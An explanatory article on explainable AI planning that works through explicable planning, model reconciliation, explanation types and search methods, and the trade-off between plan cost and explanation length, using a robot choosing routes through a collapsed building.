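# Jointly optimizing plan cost, explicability and explanation length

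## The robot's plan and the plan its observer expects

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that completes a task, given a description of that task. A planning program usually looks for the lowest-cost sequence, where cost may stand for time, energy or risk. But a person watching a robot judges its behavior against their own understanding of the task, and if that understanding is incomplete or out of date, a sound plan can look like a mistake.

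The robot can do what the person expects, even if that costs more. It can also follow its own best plan and explain what the person doesn't know, or choose a plan in between that costs somewhat more than the best one but is easier to explain. Researchers at Arizona State University have done much of the research on this choice. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call the search for such a compromise balanced planning.

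### Classical planning

The usual formal setting is classical planning, in which nothing changes unless the robot acts and every action has one known result. Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning problem, or model, as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is a set of facts (the literature says "fluents"), each true or false at a given moment. A state is the set of facts that are true in it.
- A is the set of actions. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which must be true before it can run, add effects adds(*a*), which it makes true, and delete effects dels(*a*), which it makes false.
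- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must be true at the end. Facts outside G may take any value.
- C gives each action a positive cost.

The robot can execute *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The next state is (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*), which removes the facts the action deletes and then includes the ones it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action can be executed in the state where it occurs and the final state contains the whole goal. The plan cost is the sum of the action costs, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. This format is called STRIPS, and researchers still use it. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) starts from nearly the same definition and adds preconditions that require a fact to be false.

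Whether a plan is valid or optimal depends on the model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), and set it to infinity if π does not reach the goal in M. The same sequence of actions can then cost 5 in one model and infinity in another.

### Four routes through a damaged building

Suppose a robot has to get from the entrance of a partly collapsed building to a room at the far end. An observer outside follows its progress on a floor plan drawn before the collapse. The collapse knocked down some walls, which opened two new routes. It also destroyed the floor of a third route and forced open the lock on that route's door.

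| Route | Cost | Actual condition | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | open | blocked at two points |
| B | 3 | floor gone, door unlocked | floor intact, door locked |
| C | 12 | open | open |
| D | 7 | open | blocked at one point |

Each route can be modeled as a single action. Taking route A has three preconditions: the robot is at the entrance, the first point on A is clear, and the second point is clear. The action adds the fact that the robot is in the far room and deletes the fact that it is at the entrance. Route D has one point that must be clear, B needs an intact floor and an unlocked door, and C only needs the robot to be at the entrance.

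Three plans are actually valid: A (cost 5), D (cost 7) and C (cost 12). A is therefore optimal, though B would have a cost of 3 if its floor were not missing. On the observer's floor plan, walls block A and D and a locked door blocks B, so the observer expects C. The observer correctly rules out B but for the wrong reason, since the actual obstacle is the missing floor, not the lock.

### The two models and their difference

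The robot's model is the description of the initial state, goal and actions that the robot plans with, and the theory takes it as true. The observer's model is the robot's estimate of what the person believes the robot's model to be, not a description of the person or of what the person could do in the building. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish the model the person actually holds from the robot's estimate of it, then use one symbol for both because the robot has only the estimate. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, call such an estimate a second-order theory of mind, meaning one agent's representation of how another agent represents the first.

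To compare two models one needs them in a common form. The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues breaks a model into a set of elements, each a single statement of one of six kinds:

- the initial state has fact *f*;
- the goal has fact *f*;
- action *a* has precondition *f*;
- action *a* has add effect *f*;
- action *a* has delete effect *f*;
- action *a* has cost *c*.

M_R is the robot's model, M_O is the observer's, and Γ(M) is the set of elements in a model M. The difference between the two models is Γ(M_R) Δ Γ(M_O), the set of elements that belong to only one of them, and its size is the number of those elements.

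In the route example, the two models have the same goal and actions and differ only in the initial state. The observer's model lacks four elements: the first point on A is clear, the second point on A is clear, the point on D is clear, and B's door is unlocked. It also contains one mistaken element, that B's floor is intact. A model update is one true statement that adds a missing element to the observer's model or removes a mistaken one, so five updates would make the models identical.

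The robot and its observer can also differ in how they understand the actions. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and is puzzled when it stops to tuck its arm. The person's action descriptions lack three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Learning only the first of these is enough to resolve the person's confusion.

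The number of updates depends on how the modeler wrote the model. If the modeler had used a single fact, "route A is clear", for both points on A, the models would differ in four facts instead of five. A mistaken action cost counts as two updates, because the wrong figure has to be removed and the right one added. So it makes sense to compare the number of updates for two plans within one model, but much less so across models that different people wrote.

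### Explicable planning

One response to the mismatch is to adapt the plan and leave the observer's model alone. The robot can execute an explicable plan, and the plan matches or comes close to what the observer expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the notion in a 2015 preprint, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, and the conference version by Zhang and colleagues followed in 2017. The paper opens with a robot that has to darken a bright room. The robot could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or park itself in front of the window. Parking there may well use the least battery, but hardly anyone would expect it.

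Their planner looks for a plan π that minimizes cost(π) + *w* · dist(π, π′), where π′ is the plan the person expects and *w* is the weight given to the distance between the two plans. They treat the observer's model as hidden, so they learn the distance from examples. People label each action in a set of sample plans with the task it seems to serve, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that can be labeled this way. If a rover drives back to the square it has just left for no visible reason, that action lowers the plan's explicability.

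Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start with an explicit observer's model. They treat the optimal plans in that model as the expected ones, which assumes that the person plans as well as the robot does. They then measure the distance between the robot's plan and the nearest expected plan by combining comparisons of their actions, the causal links by which one action makes another possible, and the states along the way. The action distance is 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, where X and Y are the sets of actions in the two plans. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, use cost instead of this distance. They count a plan as explicable if its cost in the observer's model is about as low as that of the best plan in that model.

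In the route example, C is perfectly explicable by any of these standards. A and D are not, and they score the same on both the action measure and the cost measure. Neither shares an action with C, so both are at distance 1, and both have infinite cost in the observer's model. However, the observer is wrong about two points on A and only one on D, which matters once the robot can talk.

Explicability measures how closely a plan matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects. It is easy to confuse with legibility, which *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines as revealing which of several possible goals the robot is pursuing.

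Explicable planning on its own has two weaknesses. First, avoiding surprise can raise the plan's cost, which here more than doubles from 5 for A to 12 for C. Second, an explicable plan may not exist. If the collapse had also closed C, the observer would believe that every route still open to the robot was blocked. Kulkarni and colleagues concede both points when they write that the observer's model can serve at best as "a guide, and not an oracle".

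A demonstration in the *Balancing* paper, with a Fetch robot in a mock search-and-rescue task, shows the second weakness. The human commander expects the robot to use a path that is blocked by rubble. The robot can stay fairly close to that path by clearing a different passage, at extra plan cost, but it still has to tell the commander that the expected path is blocked. For recurring tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest altering the environment so that the expected behavior becomes possible or less costly, though this would help little in a collapsed building.

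### Model reconciliation

The opposite response keeps the plan and changes the observer's model. Earlier work on explaining plans mostly had the planner justify its decisions in terms of its own model. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy and objected that it is adequate for an expert who knows the system from the inside but useless to someone with different beliefs about the task. They proposed model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the observer's model until the plan makes sense in it. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* calls theirs the seminal work on the topic.

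The problem has three inputs: the robot's model, the observer's model, and a plan that is optimal in the robot's model. The output is an explanation, which is a set of updates to the observer's model, and its length is the number of updates. Views differ on what an explanation has to establish. In the strict version, the plan must be optimal in the observer's updated model.

To explain route A, the robot tells the observer that both points on it are clear. In the updated model, A is valid at a cost of 5, C still costs 12, D still looks blocked and B still looks locked, so the observer now also sees A as the best route. Three of the observer's five mistakes remain, but the robot doesn't need to correct them. Both updates are necessary, because the observer would still think A was impassable if either point looked blocked.

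Because the definition ties the explanation to optimality, it suits problems like the four routes much better than planning for a vehicle with continuous dynamics. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. It points out that for hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete steps, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

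Within classical planning, the main drawback of reconciliation is that explanations can be long. Two updates are easy to take in, but a badly damaged building may differ from its floor plan in dozens of places. A commander running a whole rescue operation has little attention to spare, and the communication link to the robot may be poor. In the search-and-rescue demonstration, the robot's optimal plan takes three updates to explain, while the costlier plan that clears rubble takes one. Reconciliation as first proposed fixed the plan before searching for the shortest explanation, so it could not consider a slightly worse plan with a much shorter explanation.

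### What the robot can choose from

If the robot may choose the plan and the explanation together, the route example offers three sensible combinations.

| Plan | Plan cost | Extra cost over A | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 0 | 2 |

D is the new option, in which the robot tells the observer that the one point on that route is clear. The observer still believes A is blocked, but now sees D as the best route, with a cost of 7 compared with 12 for C. A purely explicable planner would choose C instead because it better matches the observer's expectations, and a planner that always chooses its own optimal plan would choose A because it has a lower cost.

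No row in the table beats another on both plan cost and number of updates. Going from C to D lowers plan cost by 5 units but adds one update. Going from D to A lowers it by 2 more and brings the total to two updates. Both of these are about A, and the observer no longer needs the update about D. Which row is best depends on how many updates a unit of plan cost is worth, and someone has to set that rate. The robot could also take A without explaining anything, but then the observer would see it head for what looks like a wall.

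### Standing assumptions

The robot is assumed to know the observer's model. Chakraborti and colleagues made this simplification in 2017 to concentrate on generating explanations, and said that a real system would have to learn the model. The model uses preconditions and effects to record what the observer believes, without implying that people reason in those terms. The assumption is plausible in some settings. A rescue team and its robot may start from the same map before the robot's sensors pick up changes that the team cannot see, and a factory floor has norms for how a job should go. In other settings the assumption is hard to defend, and Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call it unrealistic for robots that help disabled people at home.

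The observer only watches and does not carry out any part of the plan, so the robot does not need to model the observer's abilities or coordinate with their actions. If the observer were also in the building and needed route C kept free, the costs in the table would no longer be enough to determine what the robot should do.

Every update must be true in the robot's model, so each one moves the observer's model one element closer to the robot's. Without this rule, the robot could invent obstacles to take route A without risking a long explanation, or to justify almost any other route. Chakraborti and colleagues remark in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that a planner without the rule could produce explanations that are false according to its own model. The robot's model can also be wrong. Besch and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to open a drawer because its model has the drawer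 already open, and their system lets the user answer that the drawer is closed.

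## What an explanation must establish

Anyone building such a robot first has to decide when an explanation is sufficient. Once the observer knows that both points on route A are clear, they may accept only that A leads to the far room. They may also accept that no other route is cheaper, or still accept this whatever else they learn about the building. These standards can require different numbers of updates, and they require very different amounts of computation from the planner.

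### Valid, optimal, or optimal whatever comes later

Let U be the set of all updates that separate the observer's model from the robot's, five in the route example. An explanation E is a subset of U, M_O + E is the observer's model once the robot has given that explanation, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest valid plan in a model M. A plan π can then face three acceptance tests:

- validity: C(π, M_O + E) is finite;
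- optimality: C(π, M_O + E) = C*(M_O + E);
- monotonicity: C(π, M_O + E′) = C*(M_O + E′) for every set E′ such that E ⊆ E′ ⊆ U.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it passes the optimality test. The monotonicity test includes the optimality test, since E′ may be E itself, and also requires that the result still hold after any further true updates.

For route A, validity and optimality need the same two updates, because A looks cheapest to the observer as soon as it looks passable. This is partly luck, since an observer who had known from the start that B's door was unlocked would have expected B at a cost of 3, and the same two updates would have made A valid but not optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues warn more generally that showing a plan to be feasible is necessary but not sufficient, because other mistakes in the observer's model can still make a rival plan look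 better.

The Fetch robot's plan is already valid in the observer's model, so a planner that aimed only to establish validity would explain nothing, and the observer would still wonder why the robot tucks its arm.

The two updates for route A pass the optimality test but fail the monotonicity test. The observer still believes that B's floor is intact, and doesn't expect B only because they believe its door is locked. If they later learn that the door is unlocked, B looks like a valid route at a cost of 3 and A looks like a mistake. The new information is true, but it makes the robot's plan harder to understand. The robot can prevent this by also telling them that B's floor is gone. After those three updates, the observer can learn the facts about B's door and the point on D in any order, and no other route will appear to have a lower cost than A.

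The optimality test also has softer versions. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), the journal version of the 2017 paper, lets the plan's cost exceed the optimum by less than a fixed margin, to allow for an observer who does not plan perfectly. With a margin of 3, A would still pass after the observer learned about B's door, since it would look only 2 units worse than B.

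The same paper also considers an observer who asks about a particular alternative. If the observer asks why the robot does not take C, the robot has to show only that A is valid and has a lower cost than C. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that this can lead to a longer exchange, because the observer may name another alternative after each answer. The book's formula requires only that the plan's cost be no higher than that of any alternative the observer names. Read literally, it would let an empty explanation justify A over D, because both look blocked at first and so have infinite cost. The 2021 paper avoids this by also requiring the plan to be valid.

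### The objection to optimality

In domains with continuous change, the optimality test may be impossible to run because optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* explains that whether any plan exists is also undecidable in general. When a planner returns no plan, the user cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the planner failed to find a solution. Some restricted classes are easier. For timed automata, where the only continuous quantities are clocks, an algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state.

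Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, explain both validity and optimality in classical problems but only validity in hybrid ones. They know of no general optimal planner for PDDL+, the usual language for describing hybrid problems. Their own solver works with the number of steps in a plan, which can be a poor guide to its quality. A car covering a fixed distance needs the fewest steps if it accelerates once and brakes once, but it arrives much sooner if it keeps accelerating until halfway and then brakes. They argue that explaining validity is still useful because a user may doubt that the plan works at all.

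Their definitions show how the tests for validity and optimality differ in logic. They encode the observer's model as a set of formulas about which facts and actions are true at each time step. A plan of *n* steps is valid if at least one assignment of truth values satisfies the formulas, contains the plan and makes the goal true at step *n*. For the plan to be optimal, the goal must also be false at every earlier step in every assignment that satisfies the formulas. This definition of optimality counts steps and ignores costs. In the route example, where each route is a single action, it could not rank A above C unless the modeler split the routes into steps of equal cost.

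The objection seems weaker in classical domains, because the Fetch robot's plan needs explaining even though the observer already sees it as valid. But the optimality test assumes that the observer can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner can. An observer who cannot may accept a less complete explanation, or may remain unconvinced by one that passes the test.

One experiment, which Sreedharan and colleagues report in their book, gives the formal approach some support. Researchers showed people two versions of a map and asked them to explain to a teammate why a plan was optimal. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most of the explanations were the shortest ones that pass the optimality test. People seem to look for a shortest sufficient explanation, though the researchers had already told these participants that they had to establish optimality.

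### Four types of explanation

The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues defines four types of explanation. One is the full model patch, U, which contains every difference between the two models. It is always monotonic for a plan that is optimal in the robot's model, because the observer has nothing left to learn, and the robot can produce it without search. For route A, it includes an update about D that does not affect the choice.

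The plan patch contains only the differences that concern the actions in the plan. It is just as easy to produce, but it can leave out a mistake about another action that makes a rival plan look better, and it can include differences that do not matter. Its contents for route A depend on how one reads the definition. The robot and the observer describe taking A the same way, so a patch limited to action descriptions is empty. If the patch also covers the initial facts that the action's preconditions refer to, it has two updates.

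A minimally complete explanation is a shortest E that passes the optimality test. A minimally monotonic explanation is a shortest E that passes the monotonicity test. The table gives the authors' ratings and adds the lengths for the two examples.

| Type | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Updates for route A | Updates for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model patch | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 | 3 |
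| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes | 0 or 2 | 3 |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | no | uncertain | 2 | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | 3 | 2 |

The rating of the plan patch as concise seems generous, because for the Fetch robot it is identical to the full patch. All three differences concern driving or tucking the arm. The "no" for the monotonicity of minimally complete explanations means only that they are not guaranteed to be monotonic, though some are. A plan that is not optimal in the robot's model, such as D, can never have a monotonic explanation, because after the full set of updates, A would have a lower cost.

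### Ties and overlaps

Neither of the two minimal types has to be unique. The 2017 paper states this for monotonic explanations, and the 2021 version extends it to complete ones. Ties arise when one difference can substitute for another. Suppose the observer had known from the start that B's door was unlocked, and B had lost its ceiling as well as its floor. Either loss would then be enough to rule B out, so there would be two minimally complete explanations for A. A builder choosing between them might consider an earlier study, cited by Sreedharan and colleagues in 2021, in which people tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions over others that were formally equivalent.

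A minimally complete explanation is never longer than a minimally monotonic one, since every monotonic explanation is also complete. The shorter explanation is part of the longer one for route A, but the papers' Fetch robot example shows that this is not always the case. In that example, the minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. The monotonic explanation the papers give consists of two other facts, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

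A second monotonic explanation of the same length does contain the shorter, minimally complete one. From it, the observer learns that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the observer then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan still looks right, because tucking the arm satisfies both requirements. The choice between the two monotonic explanations matters for a robot that explains in stages. Starting from the minimally complete explanation, the robot needs one more update to reach this version but two to reach the printed one, at which point it has given the full patch.

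### Searching for a minimally complete explanation

Both minimal types need a search through possible observer models. Chakraborti and colleagues use model-space search, in which each node is a whole planning model and each step applies one update. To find a minimally complete explanation, the search starts from the observer's model and moves toward the robot's:

1. Put the observer's model in a queue, with an empty explanation and a priority of 0.
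2. Take out a model with the lowest priority.
3. Compute the cost of an optimal plan in that model. If the robot's plan has the same cost, stop and return the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference, by removing one element that the robot's model lacks or adding one that it has.
5. Put each new model in the queue with its priority raised by 1, unless the search has already examined it, and return to step 2.

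The search tests shorter explanations first, so no explanation that passes is shorter than the first one it finds. The paper describes the method as A* search, a standard technique for finding lowest-cost paths. The procedure would be the same if some updates had a higher cost than others.

In the route example, the search first tests the observer's original model and then the five models that are one update away. Route A looks blocked in all six. Of the ten models that are two updates away, exactly one has both points on Route A clear. The search stops when it reaches that model, after testing between 7 and 16 of the 32 possible models.

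To speed this up, the authors add a rule for choosing among models of equal priority. The search first tries updates that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the best plan of the current model. They reason that any incomplete explanation must still lack at least one such update, because a change that touches neither plan cannot alter how the two compare. The speedup is limited because the search must still rule out every shorter explanation before accepting a longer one. In 2017 and 2021 the authors called the rule an admissible heuristic. The book claims only that the rule never removes a valid solution.

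The slow part is step 3, since every test means solving a planning problem, and deciding whether a classical problem has a plan of at most a given length belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The approximate version replaces the test with three quicker checks:

- The robot's plan is valid in the updated model.
- The plan has become cheaper than it was in the observer's original model, or the plan the observer expected no longer works.
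- Every action in the plan has at least one effect that a later action or the goal needs, and no action in between undoes that effect.

The third check is necessary for optimality, because dropping an action that contributes nothing leaves a plan with a lower cost. But passing all three checks does not guarantee optimality. If the observer had known about B's door from the start, the two updates about A would pass every check, because they would lower A's cost from infinity to 5, even though B would still look better, at a cost of 3.

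### Searching for a minimally monotonic explanation

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot's model, where the plan is optimal by assumption, to find how much the robot can safely leave unsaid. Each step withholds one more update, which puts one of the observer's mistakes back into the model. If the plan stops being optimal, the search records that set of withheld updates and skips every larger set that contains it. It keeps the largest set that passes, and the explanation consists of all the other updates. The search must continue until no untested set could qualify, whereas the forward search can stop at its first success.

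The search for an explanation of route A begins by withholding each of the five updates on its own. If either update about A is missing, the observer thinks A is blocked. If the update about B's floor is missing, the observer thinks B is open at a cost of 3. A stays optimal without the update about D or the one about B's door, so the only pair left to test is those two. A is still optimal when the robot withholds both, and the explanation consists of the other three updates. The search has tested 7 of the 32 models.

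### Measured lengths and run times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the methods on four problems in each of three benchmark domains: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), planetary exploration (Rover) and package delivery (Logistics). They created the observer's models by randomly removing ten preconditions and effects in BlocksWorld and Rover, and five in Logistics. The 2021 version has the same results. The times below are in seconds, and those for complete explanations include the rule for choosing among models.

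| Domain | All differences | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic | Time, complete | Time, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

How much shorter a minimal explanation can be depends heavily on the domain. In Rover the robot could leave out at least eight of ten differences, but in Logistics it could leave out one at most. The plan patch was nearly as long as the full patch in Rover and just as long in Logistics, and it doesn't guarantee completeness.

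The paper's own results do not support its rule of thumb that the minimally complete explanation is strictly shorter than the monotonic one. The two were equally long in all eight Rover and Logistics problems, though in BlocksWorld the monotonic one was longer by one to three updates. Where the lengths are equal, the monotonic explanation is also minimally complete, so the observer gets the stronger guarantee without having to take in anything more.

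Monotonic explanations took much longer to compute. In one Rover problem, the search took over an hour to find a monotonic explanation of a single update, compared with 13 seconds for a complete explanation of the same length. The search for monotonic explanations works backward, starting with all the updates and withholding some of them. If the robot can safely withhold *w* updates, it can also withhold any subset of them, and the search has to examine all 2^*w* subsets. The search therefore takes longer when the explanation needs fewer updates. In a separate count for BlocksWorld, the search examined 128, 64, 32 and 32 models out of a possible 1,024. These are the powers of two expected for monotonic explanations of 3, 4, 5 and 5 updates, the lengths found in that domain. In Logistics, nearly every update was necessary, so the backward search had few possibilities to examine and finished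 sooner than the forward search.

The forward search also slows down as the models grow further apart. In another BlocksWorld test, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models had three differences and 48 to 6,850 seconds when they had ten. Newer solvers do better in some of these cases, and *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) reports large gains when explanations are long or the models are far apart.

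The shortcuts had mixed results. The rule for choosing among models cut search times in BlocksWorld by a factor of about 1.4 to 3 but made little difference elsewhere. The approximate version matched the exact lengths in ten of the twelve problems, usually without saving much time. In the other two, both in Logistics, it took about 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100 and returned three updates, although the shortest complete explanation has five. Those two explanations must therefore have left the observer with an alternative plan that looked better.

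All of these figures come from artificial errors in small benchmark problems. They are useful for comparing the methods, but the proportions may not hold for the mistakes that real people make.

### When monotonicity is worth its length

Monotonicity protects against the observer learning a true fact without the related facts needed to interpret it. It matters most when the robot does not control what the observer hears. A rescue commander gets reports from several teams, and any of them might mention B's door. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about doctors, who often have to keep their explanations consistent over a course of treatment. If the robot is the observer's only source, the minimally complete explanation is usually enough, because the robot can mention the floor if it has reason to mention the door.

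The consequences of a late objection also matter. If the commander can halt the robot halfway along A, one extra update is worth including to guard against that interruption. For a short, low-stakes task that nobody is likely to interrupt, the extra update may not be worth the commander's attention.

When the full search takes too long, a reasonable compromise is to find a minimally complete explanation and test it against each remaining update separately. For route A this takes three more tests, which reveal the problem with B's door. The robot can then include the update about the floor or keep it ready. This check is weaker than a monotonicity test because it can miss facts that mislead only in combination.

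Even a monotonic explanation covers only one plan and only the differences that the robot knows about. If the observer hears a false rumor, or another part of the building collapses, route A may look wrong again and the robot will have to compute a new explanation. Spending an hour on the backward search therefore makes little sense in a building that changes every few minutes. But if the building is fairly stable and the commander has other sources of information, the third update about route A is well worth including.

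## Weighing plan cost against explanation length

Once a builder has decided what an explanation must establish, the planner needs a weight that converts each update into an equivalent plan cost. Without that weight, the planner cannot choose among plans C (cost 12, no updates), D (cost 7, one update) and A (cost 5, two updates).

### The objective

In the *Balancing* paper, Chakraborti and colleagues put this rate into a single formula. Their planner, MEGA, looks for a plan π and an explanation E that minimize

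|E| + α · (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

subject to two conditions:

- the robot can execute π and reach the goal, so C(π, M_R) is finite;
- π is optimal in the observer's updated model, so C(π, M_O + E) = C*(M_O + E).

The term in parentheses is the plan's extra cost over the robot's own optimum. The trade-off weight α is the number of updates that one unit of extra cost is worth. A balanced plan is one chosen together with its explanation to minimize this sum.

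It is often easier to think about 1/α. Dividing the objective by a positive α doesn't change which pair minimizes it, and neither does dropping C*(M_R), which is the same for every plan. That leaves

C(π, M_R) + |E| / α

so using the weight is the same as charging a price of 1/α per update, in units of plan cost. With α at 0.25, the robot will accept up to 4 extra units of plan cost to avoid one update. Chakraborti and colleagues stress that they weigh a plan's additional cost and not its total cost, but within a single problem both lead to the same choice.

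The right value of α depends on the unit of cost. If the designer converts route costs from minutes to hours, α has to be 60 times larger to express the same preference.

### Which route wins at which weight

| Plan | Objective | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7α | **0.7** | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| D | 1 + 2α | 1.2 | **1.6** | 2.2 |
| A | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

D beats C when 1 + 2α < 7α, or α > 0.2. A beats D when 2 < 1 + 2α, or α > 0.5. So the robot takes C when α is below 0.2, D when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and A when it is above 0.5. Equivalently, it takes C if one update counts as more than 5 units of plan cost, D if it counts as between 2 and 5, and A if it counts as less than 2. Two routes tie at each threshold.

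Raising α never increases the chosen plan's cost or shortens its explanation. Suppose a pair with explanation length e₁ and extra cost x₁ is best at α₁, and a pair with e₂ and x₂ is best at a higher weight α₂. Then e₁ + α₁x₁ ≤ e₂ + α₁x₂ and e₂ + α₂x₂ ≤ e₁ + α₂x₁. Adding the two inequalities gives (α₂ − α₁)(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 0, so x₂ is at most x₁. The first inequality then implies that e₁ is at most e₂.

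Chakraborti and colleagues saw this pattern in modified versions of two domains from a planning competition. In one, a Mars rover has been upgraded to carry several samples at once, but a Martian observer knows only an older, overcautious version of the rover. Before the rover takes a picture, the Martian expects it to collect soil, transmit the soil data, drop the sample, collect rock and transmit the rock data. The rover doesn't need to do any of this, but explaining why can take six updates. At low α, the planner chose costlier plans that the Martian would find easier to accept. By the time α reached 1, it was choosing the rover's own optimal plan and the shortest explanation for it.

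### Options that no weight selects

Suppose D costs 10 instead of 7. It is still a sensible compromise, since it is cheaper than C and needs a shorter explanation than A, so neither dominates it. But its objective is now 1 + 5α, which is lower than C's only when α is above 0.5 and lower than A's only when α is below 0.2, so no value of α selects it. The robot switches directly from C to A at α = 2/7, or about 0.29.

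A graph of extra cost against number of updates shows why. The straight line from C (no updates, 7 extra) to A (two updates, none extra) passes through 3.5 at one update. A weighted sum can select D only if D lies on or below that line, so its total cost must be at most 8.5. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for an undominated option that no weighted sum can select. Such options can occur whenever the choices are discrete, as plans and explanations are.

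The usual remedy is to minimize one quantity and cap the other. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes this method, which can reach the options that weighted sums miss. With a cap of one update, the robot minimizes plan cost over C and D and chooses D, which costs 10. If two plans within the cap cost the same, the method may return the one with the longer explanation, so the planner should break ties in favor of the shorter explanation.

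A planner can also use caps to find every sensible option. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) does this for a network-design problem by solving it repeatedly, each time setting the cap just below the last value found. In the route example, a planner would start without a cap and get A, with two updates, then D with a cap of one and C with a cap of zero.

If the designer considers every update equally burdensome, the weighted sum is correct to skip D, because either C or A is better at any fixed penalty per update. The weighted sum goes wrong when the penalty per update rises with the length of the explanation. For example, a busy commander may take in one message easily and a second only with effort. If the first update adds 1 unit and the second adds 6, the totals are 12 for C, 11 for D and 12 for A, so D is the best choice. A cap on explanation length is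 an extreme case of a rising penalty, and it suits a radio link that can carry only one message.

### Planning first and explaining afterwards

Model reconciliation originally chose the plan first and explained it afterwards. This is simpler, but with the original costs it always leads to A, even when the designer would prefer D.

Planning first can also lengthen the explanation without reducing plan cost. Suppose D costs 5, the same as A. A planner that ignores the observer could choose either. If it chooses A, the robot has to give two updates, because A has no shorter explanation. A planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together picks D, which needs only one update. The number of extra updates has no fixed limit. If the observer believed A was blocked at ten points, the robot might give ten updates when one would have been enough. Chakraborti and colleagues can therefore offer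 explanations shorter than the earlier "shortest possible" ones, which were shortest only for a given plan.

A planner could avoid the second kind of loss by listing all of the robot's optimal plans and finding the shortest explanation for each. It would still miss D at its original cost of 7, and a large problem can have very many optimal plans.

### Extreme weights

Chakraborti and colleagues make two claims about extreme values of α. One is that setting α to 0 yields the most explicable plan, by which they mean the plan with the shortest explanation. This is correct, but at α = 0 the objective ignores plan cost. Suppose the building has a fifth route that the observer believes costs 12 but that actually costs 40. The observer finds it as acceptable as C, and neither route needs an explanation, so the objective is 0 for both.

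The paper's pseudocode breaks this tie by picking, within each updated model, the optimal plan that costs the robot least. It has no rule for ties between different explanations of the same length. A designer who wants the shortest explanation should therefore minimize length first, then plan cost among the remaining options. A small positive α has the same effect if α times the largest extra cost among the options is less than 1.

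The other claim is that setting α to the total number of differences between the models guarantees an optimal plan for the robot and the shortest explanation for such a plan. Let *n* be the number of differences and δ the smallest difference in cost between a suboptimal plan and an optimal one. An optimal plan needs at most *n* updates, so its objective value is at most *n*. Any other plan has an objective value of at least αδ, so the guarantee holds if α is greater than *n*/δ.

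With α equal to *n*, the claim holds if δ is greater than 1. If δ is 1, there can be a tie. Suppose A and C are the only routes, C costs 6, and the models differ only on the two points on A. At α = 2, both plans have an objective value of 2, so the planner may return C. If δ is less than 1, the claim can fail. The original route example has five differences, so α is 5, which selects A when the costs are in minutes. When they are in hours, the thresholds rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 12 and 30, and the same α selects C, the most expensive of the three routes.

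*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar condition for a planner that treats explaining as an action with a cost. The total cost of all possible updates must not exceed the gap in cost between the best plan and the next-best. If the two amounts are equal and the best plan needs every update, this allows a tie between the two plans. The paper also claims that the gap is at least the difference between the two lowest action costs, which would give designers an easy way to scale the update costs, but this isn't true in general. Suppose actions cost 3 or 5, and the best plan uses three actions of cost 3 while the next-best uses two of cost 5. The plans cost 9 and 10, so the gap is 1, although the two action costs differ by 2.

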